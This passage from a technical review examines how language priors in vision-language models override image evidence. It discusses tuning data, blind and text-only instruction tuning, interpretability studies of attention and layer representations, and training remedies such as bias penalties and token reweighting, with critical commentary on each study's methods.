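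The reasoning exercises go further beyond the picture. Asked what challenges the people with the SUV face, GPT-4 wrote that the luggage must not block the driver's view or make the passengers uncomfortable. A language model can predict most of this from the word "luggage" and the question. One of the sample conversations that GPT-4 had to imitate, about a fire hydrant in deep snow, ends with an answer about public transport delays, difficult journeys to work or classes, and extra strain on roofs and power lines, none of which appear in the captions. Another sample explains at length how cross-country skiing differs from downhill skiing, which needs no picture. For answers like these, the image contribution to most tokens is probably close to zero, and training on them can only strengthen the text-only part.

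These examples are useful because users ask for explanations and advice as well as descriptions, and an assistant needs general knowledge to provide them. Most of the visual facts in the data also come from captions written by people who had seen the photographs. But a model may learn to mix what is visible with what usually accompanies it, without marking the difference.

The prompt also told GPT-4 to ask only questions with definite answers and to avoid uncertain details, so a model tuned on these data rarely sees an example where the right response is that the picture does not show enough. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on VizWiz, which contains many questions that cannot be answered from the picture. With its normal prompt, the model recognised only 11.1% of these questions as unanswerable. When instructed to reply "Unanswerable" if the information was insufficient, it recognised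 67.8%. The model could often detect that information was missing, but by default it answered anyway. When the picture does not contain the answer, a model that still gives one has to rely mainly on its language prior.

Something similar happens when the picture contains the answer but the vision encoder cannot resolve it. Suppose a tuning set describes the logos on distant caps, but all distant caps produce nearly the same visual tokens. The model then minimizes its loss by naming each logo as often as it occurs among such caps. Training therefore teaches the model to guess by frequency, even if every answer in the data is correct. This may be how too much detail in the training answers leads the model to invent details, as Liu and colleagues suspect it does.

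### Tuning with the images left out

Removing the images is a direct way to test how much a model can learn from the text of the tuning data. Han and colleagues did this with the two backbones they had pretrained on one trillion tokens each. They first tuned each model on the instructions and answers alone, which they call blind visual instruction tuning, and then ran the usual tuning with images.

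| Benchmarks | Language mix | With blind step | Balanced mix | With blind step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 48.16 | 49.59 | 50.90 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 30.30 | 29.02 | 31.25 |
| Text and charts | 21.49 | 20.77 | 23.63 | 22.60 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 47.01 | 46.59 | 47.32 |
| All 16 | 37.32 | 38.20 | 38.64 | 39.56 |

The extra step raised the overall score of both models by about 0.9 points, even though it contained no visual information. Han and colleagues give two reasons. The model learns the task format first, so it can use the second step to learn how to use the images. It also learns to answer some questions from its existing knowledge, without the picture.

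The pattern of the results supports the second reason. The largest gains were on knowledge questions, where a model can often infer the answer from the wording. Scores fell on questions about text and charts, because a model usually cannot guess the text on a sign or an axis label. If the blind step had taught only the format, it is not obvious why these scores would fall. The same pattern appeared with both backbones, so it is less likely to be due to chance. However, Han and colleagues did not compare the blind step with an equally long extra round that included the images, so some of the gain may come from additional training on the same questions and answers.

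They advise against making the blind step standard practice, because a model that receives no image should point this out instead of answering. Many finished models already fail to do so. In 2025, Han and colleagues gave a range of models two multiple-choice questions about images but left the images out. When asked which of four things was visible, GPT-5 chose a person's arm and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the image. On the other question, Claude Opus 4.1 described a street with buildings and trees. The prompts told the models to choose an option, so some of these answers may reflect instruction following more than a failure to recognize that the image was missing.

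### Text instructions that have nothing to do with images

The blind step used questions about pictures. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary text exercises, such as classifying advertisements or summarising conversations, also improve performance on visual tasks. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had no instruction tuning, and trained a projector on the same 558,000 captioned images as LLaVA-1.5. They then tuned each model on 186,000 examples, varying the proportions of text-only and visual exercises. The table shows the average scores on five visual benchmarks.

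| Tuning data | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.59 | 49.61 |
| Text only | 46.95 | 52.55 |
| Images only | 57.61 | 54.77 |
| 6% text | 57.53 | 59.49 |
| 25% text | 58.57 | 62.58 |
| 75% text | 59.13 | 62.25 |

Training on text exercises alone improved the visual scores of both models. The improvement was 29% as large as that from the same number of visual exercises for the 3B model, and 57% as large for the 8B model. Both models scored higher after training on a mixture of 75% text and 25% visual exercises than after training on 186,000 visual exercises, even though the mixture contained only 46,500 visual ones. Training on the mixture also took about half as many tokens, because each image adds 576.

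Part of the improvement comes from learning the answer format. Before tuning, both models gave the same answer, "yes" or "no", to every question on two of the five benchmarks, POPE and MME. These two benchmarks account for half of the total improvement for the 3B model with 75% text. A model that starts to vary its answers can gain many points on them without getting better at perceiving images, if it could already extract some information from them. When Tu and colleagues replaced the 3B backbone with a version that had already learned to follow instructions, the average score rose from 59.13 to 60.98, which also suggests that training on text instructions carries over to images.

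Format is only part of the explanation. The large difference between text-only tuning and tuning on 75% text shows that the visual examples also mattered, especially for the 3B model, though a relatively small number of them provided most of the benefit. Tu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model learns the general skill from language, and a few images then connect it to vision. But they left out tasks such as captioning and reading text in pictures, and the results of the blind step suggest that reading text is the task that most needs visual training.

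These results also complicate the idea that training on text makes a model neglect images. Replacing three quarters of the visual training examples with text did not lower the average score on visual benchmarks. However, those benchmarks do not test whether the models became more likely to call a green banana yellow.

### Captions that do not match the backbone's own style

In *Decoupled Proxy Alignment*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the problem one step earlier, in the alignment stage. They use "language prior" broadly, to mean a model's typical style, vocabulary and grammar as well as its knowledge of the world. They call the mismatch between the backbone's prior and that of the training captions "language prior conflict". They argue that the model reduces its loss by adapting to the captions' style, and so learns less about how words correspond to images.

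This can happen even when the backbone is frozen, as it is during the alignment stage of LLaVA-1.5, because the projector can produce visual tokens that influence the backbone's style, much as a written instruction would. Liu and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in InstructBLIP, where the visual tokens had to control the length of the answer. If the projector learns to produce tokens that act like the instruction "write a long, polished description", the loss falls for every caption, whatever the picture shows.

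Tan and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that better captions do not help every model. They trained projectors for several backbones on different caption sets, then tuned all the models on the same instructions. The table shows the average scores on eight visual benchmarks.

| Backbone | Short, noisy captions | Detailed GPT-4 captions | Detailed human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.9 | 49.0 | 52.4 |
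| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.1 | 48.2 | 51.6 |

Qwen2.5 did slightly worse with the GPT-4 captions than with the short ones, while the other two models improved by more than two points. In a separate comparison on one benchmark, Vicuna 7B also did better with the GPT-4 captions. Tan and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's earlier training had made it more familiar with GPT-4's style, and that Qwen2.5's stronger language skills led it to focus on the text of long captions.

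The evidence for this is weak. The decline is less than one point, and Qwen2.5 improved at reading text in pictures and documents. Long captions alone cannot explain the decline, because the detailed human captions raised the model's average by 2.5 points. The cause could be a conflict of style or a difference in what the captions describe.

Tan and colleagues took 100 examples from each of two caption sets and had GPT-4.1 sort the words into visual words, which depend on the image, and language words, which depend on language. They then compared Qwen2.5's loss on each word before and after training. With the short captions, the loss on visual words fell and the loss on language words hardly changed on average. With the GPT-4 captions, the loss on visual words rose, and the loss on language words fluctuated widely, falling for frequent words and rising for others.

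One would expect the loss on visual words to increase if learning the style interfered with learning from the image. But Tan and colleagues report the changes as percentages, which can exaggerate small differences. A rise in loss from 0.01 to 0.02 is an increase of 100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 is a decrease of only 50%, although the change is 200 times as large. The loss on a visual word also depends on its language prior, so it can rise because the word has become less probable from the text, even if the image contribution has stayed the same. To distinguish these cases, one would need to measure the loss without the image too, as Chen and Li did for whole answers.

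Tan and colleagues based their remedy on their diagnosis, and it raised average scores. They first train a temporary copy of the backbone on the captions without the images, so that it learns their style. They then freeze this copy and use it to train the projector. Because the copy has already learned the style, conveying it through the projector would do little to lower the loss. Like blind instruction tuning, this method trains on the text alone before adding images, but Tan and colleagues then discard the copy and attach the projector to the original backbone. What the copy learned from the captions alone therefore does not remain in the finished model's backbone.

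## How the prior overrides image evidence inside the model

A model's answer may show whether it followed the image or its language prior, but not how it produced that answer. To learn how, researchers examine the backbone, which processes the prompt in a series of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5 7B). Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other tokens, using several heads that each compute their own weights. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so information added by an early layer can persist to the final layer.

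The model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. If the picture shows a blue banana, information about the colour has to reach this position from the visual tokens, directly or through other tokens. If too little of it arrives, the prior determines the answer.

### How much attention the image receives

Zhao and colleagues measured how LLaVA-1.5 distributes its attention as it generates text. Only the first two layers gave considerable weight to the visual tokens, and the deeper layers attended mostly to text. They report the same pattern for Qwen-VL and Qwen2-VL, and for two models without a separate vision encoder, EVE and Fuyu. They attribute this pattern to the small scale of visual training.

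Attention to the image also declined as the answer grew longer, while attention to text increased. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency, learned from text, to attend most to nearby words. The visual tokens are near the start of the sequence, so each new word increases their distance from the next prediction.

Attention to the image would decline somewhat even without this habit, because attention weights always add up to 1. If a prompt has 576 visual tokens and 50 text tokens, and all tokens get equal weight, the image receives 92% of the attention. After the model writes 200 more tokens, also weighted equally, the image's share falls to 70%. Later words in an answer may also depend less on the image, as "not ripe yet" does after "green". A stricter test would compare early and late words that depend equally on the image.

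Early layers may copy image information into the text tokens, where later layers can use it. Low attention to the image tokens in the deeper layers therefore does not prove that those layers make no use of the image.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason why models might use images late, which is that text enters the backbone less processed than images do. A word's initial vector is the same in every sentence. In PaliGemma 3B, a small LVLM from Google, the nearest neighbours of words such as "car" were variants of the same word rather than words with similar meanings. Visual tokens have already passed through the vision encoder, and the nearest neighbours of an image patch were patches with related content. Shanbhag and colleagues say text tokens have lower "semantic density", and argue that the early layers mainly build up the meaning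 of the text before the model uses the image.

To test this, they took eight words from each image's caption and replaced the visual token most similar to each word with that word's vector. Attention to these positions rose in early, middle and late layers. They conclude that text attracts more attention because it needs more processing. But a backbone pretrained on text may attend more to vectors that look like words, whatever their density. They did not retrain a model with denser text tokens, which would be necessary to separate the two explanations.

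In another experiment, they copied the visual tokens' vectors from layers 2–4 into the last three of the 18 layers. This barely changed the output, whereas doing the same with the text tokens' vectors changed it drastically. They take this as evidence that visual tokens need little processing. However, the text tokens include the last position, so copying an early vector there erases the prediction. The small effect of the visual tokens would also be expected if the model had already extracted the information it used from them in earlier layers.

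The models also differed, and in Qwen2-VL 2B, text tokens gave the average visual token more weight than the average text token (0.0032 versus 0.0012). Such averages can understate the image's total share of attention because an image has so many tokens. PaliGemma 3B has 1,024 image tokens, so an average weight of only 0.0005 would give the image about half of all attention.

### Comparing the layers with and without the image

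Long and colleagues developed a method that uses the vectors inside the model instead of attention weights. They run the model twice on the same question, with and without the image, and record the vector at the last position after every layer. They call each run's series of vectors a chain of embedding. For each layer, they compute the distance d between the two vectors as one minus their cosine similarity, so d is zero when the vectors point in the same direction.

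Long and colleagues group the questions by whether the image changes the model's answer. In the early layers, the average distance is about the same for both groups. From a certain layer onwards, which they call the visual integration point (l*), the distance is clearly larger for the questions whose answer changes. This point is around layers 18–20 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and layers 20–22 in Gemma 3 4B. In three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, it comes about 60% of the way through the network. They found such a point in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets.

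To measure how much the image affects a single question, they average the distance over the layers from l* to the last layer, L:

TVI = [1 / (L − l* + 1)] · Σ d(z_l with image, z_l without image),

where z_l is the vector after layer l and the sum runs from l* to L. TVI stands for total visual integration. A low value means that the model's computation is much the same as it would be without the image, which suggests reliance on the prior. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, TVI had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers on *VLind-Bench*. The same average over the layers before l* had a correlation of only 0.15. TVI was also lower on ViLP, with its predictable answers, than on MMBench. Larger versions of Gemma 3 had higher values, after an adjustment for the length of their vectors.

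The answer depends on the last layer's vector, so the final layers' vectors with and without the image should differ more for questions on which the image changes the answer. The existence of an integration point is therefore not very surprising, and how late the difference begins is more informative. TVI's correlation with correct answers is also to be expected, because the usual answer to a question about a counterfactual image is wrong, and a model that answers as it would without the image will usually fail. TVI measures only the size of the change, and an image can also move a model towards a wrong answer.

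### From recognising the scene to completing the sentence

Fang and colleagues looked for the point of failure by asking simple questions about the same picture. They divided the task into four stages, intended as a diagnostic tool and not as a description of the steps inside the model. For the beach scene, they first asked whether soccer was present. In the second stage, they asked whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, which was true. In the third, they asked whether the women were playing volleyball and the men soccer, which the model should deny. The fourth stage was the original task of filling the gap in the sentence.

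One study compared biased cases, in which the model kept its wrong answer from the text, with unbiased cases, in which it corrected its wrong answer when given the image. The table shows how often the models answered correctly in each type of case.

| Model | Object present | True relations | Swapped relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% / 98.7% | 87.5% / 94.4% | 16.1% / 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% / 78.2% | 74.4% / 89.4% | 25.6% / 57.6% |
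| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4% / 93.9% | 88.6% / 95.8% | 25.0% / 52.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8% / 95.4% | 83.8% / 97.5% | 29.7% / 61.1% |

In biased cases, Gemma 3 4B usually recognised the object and confirmed the true relations, but it rejected the misleading swapped relations only 16.1% of the time. Averaged over the four models, the gap between unbiased and biased cases was 9.8 percentage points for the object, 10.7 for the true relations and 33.7 for the swapped relations. Fang and colleagues conclude that language bias arises largely when a model fails to rule out the misleading alternative.

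The design of the questions complicates this conclusion. The right reply is "yes" at the first two stages and "no" at the third, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%, 100% and 0%. Gemma's results in biased cases are close to this. If it agrees both that the women are playing soccer and that they are playing volleyball, its first reply does not show that it knows who is playing what. It may have registered women, men and both sports without connecting them correctly, which would be partly a failure of perception. The image would then provide little evidence for either answer and the prior would determine the reply, as in the banana example with a small likelihood ratio. The third stage also nearly repeats the original task, since a model that fills the gap with "volleyball" will probably say that the women are playing it.

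### How a strong prior relates to errors

To measure the strength of the prior, Fang and colleagues compare the probability of the word w that the model chooses from the text alone with the probability of the correct word g:

prior score = p(w|text) / [p(w|text) + p(g|text)].

If the text gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02, the score is 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97. They also had people list the visual details relevant to the answer and count how many the sentence already mentions. In one picture of a woman holding a baby, the sentence covers four of five details, a coverage of 0.8. They then fitted the regression

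ln[P(correct) / P(wrong)] = β₀ + β_C · coverage + β_P · prior score.

The table shows the coefficients for all 2,839 items. The last two columns show how often the models completed the sentence correctly after passing all three earlier stages.

| Model | β_C | β_P | Prior score below 0.99 | Prior score 0.99 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.41 | −1.74 | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.21 | −1.91 | 94.1% | 92.3% |
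| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.08 | −1.61 | 95.7% | 91.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.17 | −3.01 | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.08 | −3.71 | 92.6% | 90.5% |

A stronger prior went with more errors in all five models. For Gemma 3 4B, an increase in the score from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.87), or about 0.42, which would lower an accuracy of 80% to about 63%. Higher coverage went with fewer errors, except in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where the effect was not statistically significant.

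The score depends on whether the prior is correct as well as on how strong it is. If the model's choice from the text is already correct, w and g are the same word and the score is exactly 0.5, however confident the model is. The regression uses the same items for every model, so it very probably includes many such cases. These cases are also the easiest, because the model only needs to keep its answer. Part of the negative coefficient may therefore reflect whether the prior was right rather than how strong it was.

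The last two columns avoid some of this problem. Among models that had passed the first three stages by correctly answering every question about the scene, accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the prior was very strong. The groups are small, though, and one has only 43 cases. Even with a very strong prior, these models were right at least 89.9% of the time, so the prior seldom led them to a wrong answer.

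Fang and colleagues also reworded sentences to weaken the prior without changing the facts. In one sentence, a girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman "is holding up to her __". Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered "nose". When they changed the ending to "is holding in front of her __", the prior score of "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148 and the model answered "face". They made 100 such pairs for each model but selected them to show that the effect can occur, so the pairs do not measure how common it is.

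### Changing the computation

Researchers can test whether a part of the model's computation decides an answer by altering that part and seeing whether the answer changes. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 575 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. When asked the colour of "this" strawberry or other object, the models were right 82–84% of the time. They were right only 38–47% of the time when asked the colour of "most" strawberries or other objects of that kind, because they often named the colour in the picture.

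Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the vector after each layer into word probabilities as if it were the final one. When the question was about "most" strawberries, the usual colour gained probability in the middle and late layers, but the colour in the picture often became more probable afterwards. In LLaVA-NeXT, the more probable of the two colours changed at least once in 58% of these colour examples, compared with 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

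They then computed a steering vector for each layer:

s = average of (h for "this" − h for "most"),

where h is the vector at the last position and the picture is the same for both questions. Adding s in a few middle-to-late layers changed 90–94% of the tested answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture. Subtracting it reversed the change in only 46–57% of cases. The vector also contains the difference in meaning between the two questions, however. Adding it may therefore lead the model to answer a different question instead of giving the image more weight on the same one.

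Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, paired unfinished sentences with pictures that contradicted the usual ending. Given only the text "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT 7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. When the model also saw a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. Across 436 examples, the usual word remained more probable than the word that matched the picture in only 27%.

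In one study that applied the logit lens to separate parts of each layer, attention tended to favour what the picture showed, while the MLPs tended to favour what is usually true. Both tendencies were strongest in the upper layers. Research on text-only models also locates stored facts in the MLPs, so the result is consistent with a prior that comes from text pretraining. But visual instruction tuning also updates the MLPs, and only a comparison with the language model before that tuning could separate the two influences.

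Ortu and colleagues next picked the 20 heads that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured the usual word. They multiplied the first group's attention to visual tokens by (1 − λ) and the second group's attention to text by (1 + λ). The model favoured the usual word in up to 74% of examples when λ was positive, and in as few as 16% when it was negative. The same changes to 100 random heads had little effect. Suppressing the image attention of the heads that favoured the picture did not change accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present. These heads therefore seem to matter mainly when picture and knowledge conflict.

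*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports a search in five models for the attention heads that affect whether an answer follows the image or prior knowledge. The researchers showed each model the same picture with a question about either the object's colour "here" or its "usual" colour. They then copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other to see which heads changed the answer. Only 2.5–4.8% of heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Disabling the heads that promoted the change to the usual colour switched 68–96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but altered only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the picture. The researchers conclude that models follow the image by default and need these heads to override it with prior knowledge.

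In this experiment, prior knowledge gives the right answer to the question about the usual colour. The researchers also kept only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. This excluded the typical case of language bias, in which a model calls this blue banana yellow. The heads may be needed to follow a request for general knowledge, but it is unclear whether they also cause that error. The researchers acknowledge that the asymmetry may partly reflect the difference between the two questions. When they instead identified heads by changing only the picture, disabling those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of answers about the picture.

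In these studies, models follow the image by default under favourable conditions. A recoloured strawberry or a sun in place of the moon is easy to see, so the likelihood ratio is probably large enough to overcome even a strong prior. A fifth leg is harder to detect, and the models in Vo and colleagues' tests nearly always gave the usual number of legs.

The studies disagree about whether the prior or the image takes effect first. According to Golovanevsky and colleagues, the prior leads at first and the image then overtakes it. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, information that favours the image takes effect 3 to 19 layers before information that favours the prior. One reason for caution about the first account is that it relies on the logit lens. When Long and colleagues used the logit lens to compute TVI from word probabilities, TVI's correlation with correct answers on *VLind-Bench*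 dropped from 0.72 to around −0.2. Both accounts place much of the competition between the prior and the image in the middle and late layers.

### A misleading prompt inside the model

*Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how misleading text in the prompt affects four models. The models were asked to locate an item in screenshots, while the prompt named a place where the item had supposedly been before. This "prior" comes from the prompt rather than from pretraining, so the experiment concerns deference to text.

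The misleading text reversed 4.1–33.5% of the answers that had been correct without it, compared with 1.5–3.7% for irrelevant text. Gong and colleagues recorded the vectors at the last position with each kind of text and looked for directions shared by the differences between them. In new examples, 32 directions in the 4,096-dimensional space accounted for 50–64% of the change.

They then tested 66 cases in which a model answered correctly when given irrelevant text but chose the outdated place when given the misleading text. Removing a quarter of the change along 16 common directions corrected the answer in 60 of them. The method needs the vector from the run with irrelevant text, so it is useful for diagnosing the error but would not be a practical remedy.

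When researchers shuffled the pairs of vectors before computing the directions, the edits still corrected 59 cases. The directions from the shuffled pairs described the change in new examples less well, but produced edits that pointed in much the same direction. Changing an answer therefore does not prove that researchers have found the exact directions in which the model represents a conflict.

### Whether more attention to the image helps

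If models neglect the image because they attend too little to it, raising their attention to it should reduce the bias. Fang and colleagues cite some studies in which this reduced invented details and others in which the bias remained. Long and colleagues used an existing method, PAI, to raise Qwen2.5-VL 7B's attention to visual tokens. TVI, which measures how much the image changes the model's computation, rose from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy improved only from 50.0% to 52.3%.

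Attention also did not reliably predict correct answers. Its correlation with correctness was 0.09 on VLind-Bench and −0.04 on ViLP for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and 0.50 and 0.07 for InternVL3 8B.

An attention weight determines how much of a token's information a head passes on, but that information may be irrelevant. In the beach scene, more attention to the whole image would strengthen the evidence for volleyball as well as for soccer. The model needs information about the women. In a small test of 20 pictures, Ortu and colleagues found that the heads in Gemma 3 12B that favoured the image focused on the unusual object. These heads typically gave it 4.4 times as much attention as the background, while random heads gave it slightly less than they gave the background.

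Averaging over all attention heads can hide specialised ones. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the image put about 60% of their attention on it, compared with a model-wide average of 22%. In PaliGemma, the heads identified in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* attended strongly to the image for both questions but passed on different information for each, so increasing their attention to the image would not address the difference.

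### Missing or unused visual evidence

A wrong answer can match the prior even when the prior did not override any image evidence. The vision encoder may have missed the relevant detail, or the detail may be in the visual tokens but never reach the position where the model predicts its answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) suggests that low resolution and tangled visual representations, along with language priors, lead models to give the same answer to an optical illusion after the picture has changed. The paper does not test these explanations separately.

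*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* argues that missing visual evidence is not the main cause of these errors, at least for colour. The researchers read colours from the models' internal states and also measured how much those states differed between an ordinary picture and its recoloured version. In most of the ten models, the difference was about as large whether the model then gave the object's usual colour or the colour in the picture. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, however, the states differed 20% more when it answered correctly, so weak visual encoding may have contributed to its 33 errors.

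They also replaced the vectors of all tokens in a middle layer with those from the ordinary picture. This changed 60–84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the usual one. In most models, replacing only the visual tokens had almost the same effect, while replacing only the last position had almost none. The colour information was evidently still in the visual tokens at that depth. The experiment shows that the models use this information when they answer correctly, but not why they give the usual colour in the other cases.

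*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) summarises research that traces some failures with basic shapes and simple visual arithmetic to the language model, even when the encoder has represented the image adequately. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) found that models also left image information unused when matching corresponding points in two images. For matches based on meaning, a classifier did better with the visual tokens than with the vector at the answer position in all three models. At the answer position of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier was right 43.3% of the time, about as often as the model itself (43.8%). Text alone gives little indication of which points match, so a strong language prior is unlikely to explain these errors.

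Visual instruction tuning cannot recover details that LLaVA-1.5's frozen encoder has lost, but it can change how the backbone passes on the remaining details and how much weight it gives them against the prior.

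## How far visual instruction tuning can correct the imbalance

Ordinary visual instruction tuning already corrects part of the imbalance, because some of its answers depend on image details that a language model cannot guess. Han and colleagues tested which abilities rely on such data by removing examples from Cambrian-7M, an instruction dataset. They used a multimodal model to sort its 5 million image examples into 1.8 million about perception, 0.6 million about reasoning and 2.6 million others. They then tuned five versions of an LVLM: one on all the data, one with half and one with none of the perception examples, and one with half and one with none of the reasoning examples.

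With all the data, the model scored 38.0% on general questions, 25.8% on knowledge, 17.7% on text and charts, and 43.5% on vision-centric tasks. Removing the perception examples lowered the text-and-chart and general scores the most, and the other two modestly. Removing the reasoning examples hardly affected the perception tasks and modestly lowered the knowledge and vision-centric scores. Han and colleagues conclude that perception depends more on visual instruction tuning than reasoning does.

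The sizes of the two sets may explain part of this difference. Removing all the perception examples cut the image data by 36%, while removing all the reasoning examples cut it by 12%. Han and colleagues did not test removing the same number of random examples, which would have shown how much of each drop came from having less data. The large effect on text and charts is still plausible, since their blind tuning step lowered scores on the same tasks.

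These scores measure ability, not language bias, and direct measurements of the bias before and after tuning are rare. Chen and Li's gains R and B leave out the competing answer. A better measure would be the log-odds

log p(green|x,v) − log p(yellow|x,v)

for the same counterfactual images before and after tuning. Learning to answer in one word makes both colours more probable by the same factor, so its effect would cancel out. The log-odds would change only if the model's prior or its use of the image changed.

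Most studies instead compare ordinary tuning with a modified recipe. The modifications change the loss, the data or the backbone's computation.

### Penalising what the model learns from text alone

Chen and Li's Language Bias Regularization adds a penalty on the text-only gain B to the usual loss:

L_total = L_tuning + α · |B|,

where α is 10⁻⁵. During tuning, they run the model on each example with and without the image. They compute the text-only probability from before tuning once and store it. The penalty grows whenever the text-only probability moves away from this starting value in either direction.

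The penalty is very small. It adds 0.0005 to the loss when training has raised the text-only log-probability of an answer by 50. Chen and Li nevertheless report that larger values of α held B down more strongly during training, although a value of 10⁻⁷ had almost no effect.

B can be lower even when the model has learned nothing more from the image. Suppose the penalty in the earlier one-word format example keeps B at zero while R still rises by 3.89. The image contribution then grows by 3.89 because the model has learned to use the one-word format when there is a picture, even though it is no better at recognising colours.

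On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the penalty raised the score on ScienceQA from 66.8% to 69.4% and on VizWiz from 50.1% to 54.0%. Most other changes were small, such as the rise from 45.8% to 46.0% on TextVQA. The score on RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs of real scenes, fell from 55.4% to 54.9%. The ScienceQA gain shrank to 0.6 points on LLaVA-1.5 13B and 0.4 on LLaVA-NeXT 3B, but VizWiz improved by 4 points on LLaVA-NeXT as well. The VizWiz gains could come from less guessing on its unanswerable questions, but Chen and Li report only an overall score.

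One of the other penalties tested, −log σ(R − B), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, directly rewards growth in the image contribution. It scored slightly higher than the original penalty on ScienceQA (69.9%) but lower on TextVQA (45.6%) and MME (1,501 compared with 1,525). It should have been the most effective penalty if language bias were mainly a matter of R and B rising together. Starting with a larger α and reducing it during training eliminated the drop on RealWorldQA, where the score rose to 55.6%.

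The effect on hallucination depends on how it is measured. On Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with a list of those in the picture, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 54.7% to 52.2%. On MMHalBench, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 59% to 57%. Chen and Li argue that such tests miss many errors, so they had three people check descriptions of 100 photographs for wrong objects, attributes, states, numbers, actions and relations. The count fell 22%, from 155 errors to 121, although the descriptions were slightly longer. This is the best evidence for the method, but Chen and Li do not say in their account of the procedure whether the checkers knew which model had written each description.

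Better data had a larger effect than the penalty in one direct comparison. Adding PixMo captions raised the VizWiz score by 7.5 points, while the penalty raised it by 3.9. Using both brought the score to 59.9%, only 2.3 points higher than with the captions alone.

### Giving more weight to words that need the image

Training can put more weight on the words that describe the image, rather than limit what the model learns from text. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, had people examine 100 web captions and found that only 31.3% of the words related directly to the picture. Their method, PRIOR, applies this weighting during training on captions, before instruction tuning.

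They first train a language model on captions alone. For each caption token tᵢ, this reference model gives a probability p_ref, and the token receives the weight

wᵢ = 1 − p_ref(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

The loss for a caption with k tokens is then

L = −Σ (k · wᵢ / Σwⱼ) · log p(tᵢ | v, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a caption has four tokens, and the reference model gives three of them a probability of 0.9 and the last 0.1. The raw weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Scaling them to sum to four gives each easy token a weight of 0.33 and the hard token a weight of 3, nine times as much.

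PRIOR can also give a high weight to words that describe nothing visible in the image. One of the paper's examples is a caption for a picture of a house in Seattle that sold for $365,500. A language model cannot guess the price, so PRIOR gives it a high weight even though the picture does not show it. Training on such a token encourages the model to invent prices.

Tan and colleagues use a weight that avoids this problem in the second component of Decoupled Proxy Alignment, the method that first adapts a temporary copy of the backbone to the style of the captions. For each token, they compare the model's own predictions with and without the image:

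δᵢ = p(tᵢ | v, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Here δ is the difference between a word's probability with the image and without it. The method limits δ to a fixed range, smooths it and scales the results into weights. The price of the house gets a low weight because the image does not make it more probable. The drawback is that the weight depends on what the model can already recognize in the image. If the model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.03 with the image and 0.02 without it, the difference is only 0.01, so the word gets little weight even though the model most needs to learn it.

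Chen and colleagues tested PRIOR on two kinds of model. The first joined a CLIP encoder to Llama 3.2 3B, and they trained only the projector. The second was an 8-billion-parameter model without a separate encoder. They trained each model for 5,000 updates on batches of 512, then instruction-tuned it for 20 updates so that it could answer questions.

At the end of training, the average relative improvement over ordinary caption training was 18.6% for the model with an encoder and 7.9% for the one without. This is partly because the ordinary models' scores on some benchmarks peaked earlier in training and then fell. Comparing each method's best score on each of the six measures gives average improvements of about 12% and 4%. For the model with an encoder, the best score on MMStar was 34.9%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training, and the best score on POPE was 75.0%, compared with 69.5%.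 These models had only 20 updates of instruction tuning and were still weak, and the experiment does not show whether the advantage would last through a full tuning stage.

Tan and colleagues did tune their models fully, and they applied their weights in both visual stages. Across all nine combinations of three backbones and three sets of captions, Decoupled Proxy Alignment raised the average over eight benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.9 points compared with ordinary training. One of the benchmarks, NaturalBench, pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so a model cannot succeed by always giving the most likely answer. Scores on NaturalBench also rose in all nine, by 0.5 to 4.4 points, but remained between 15% and 22%.

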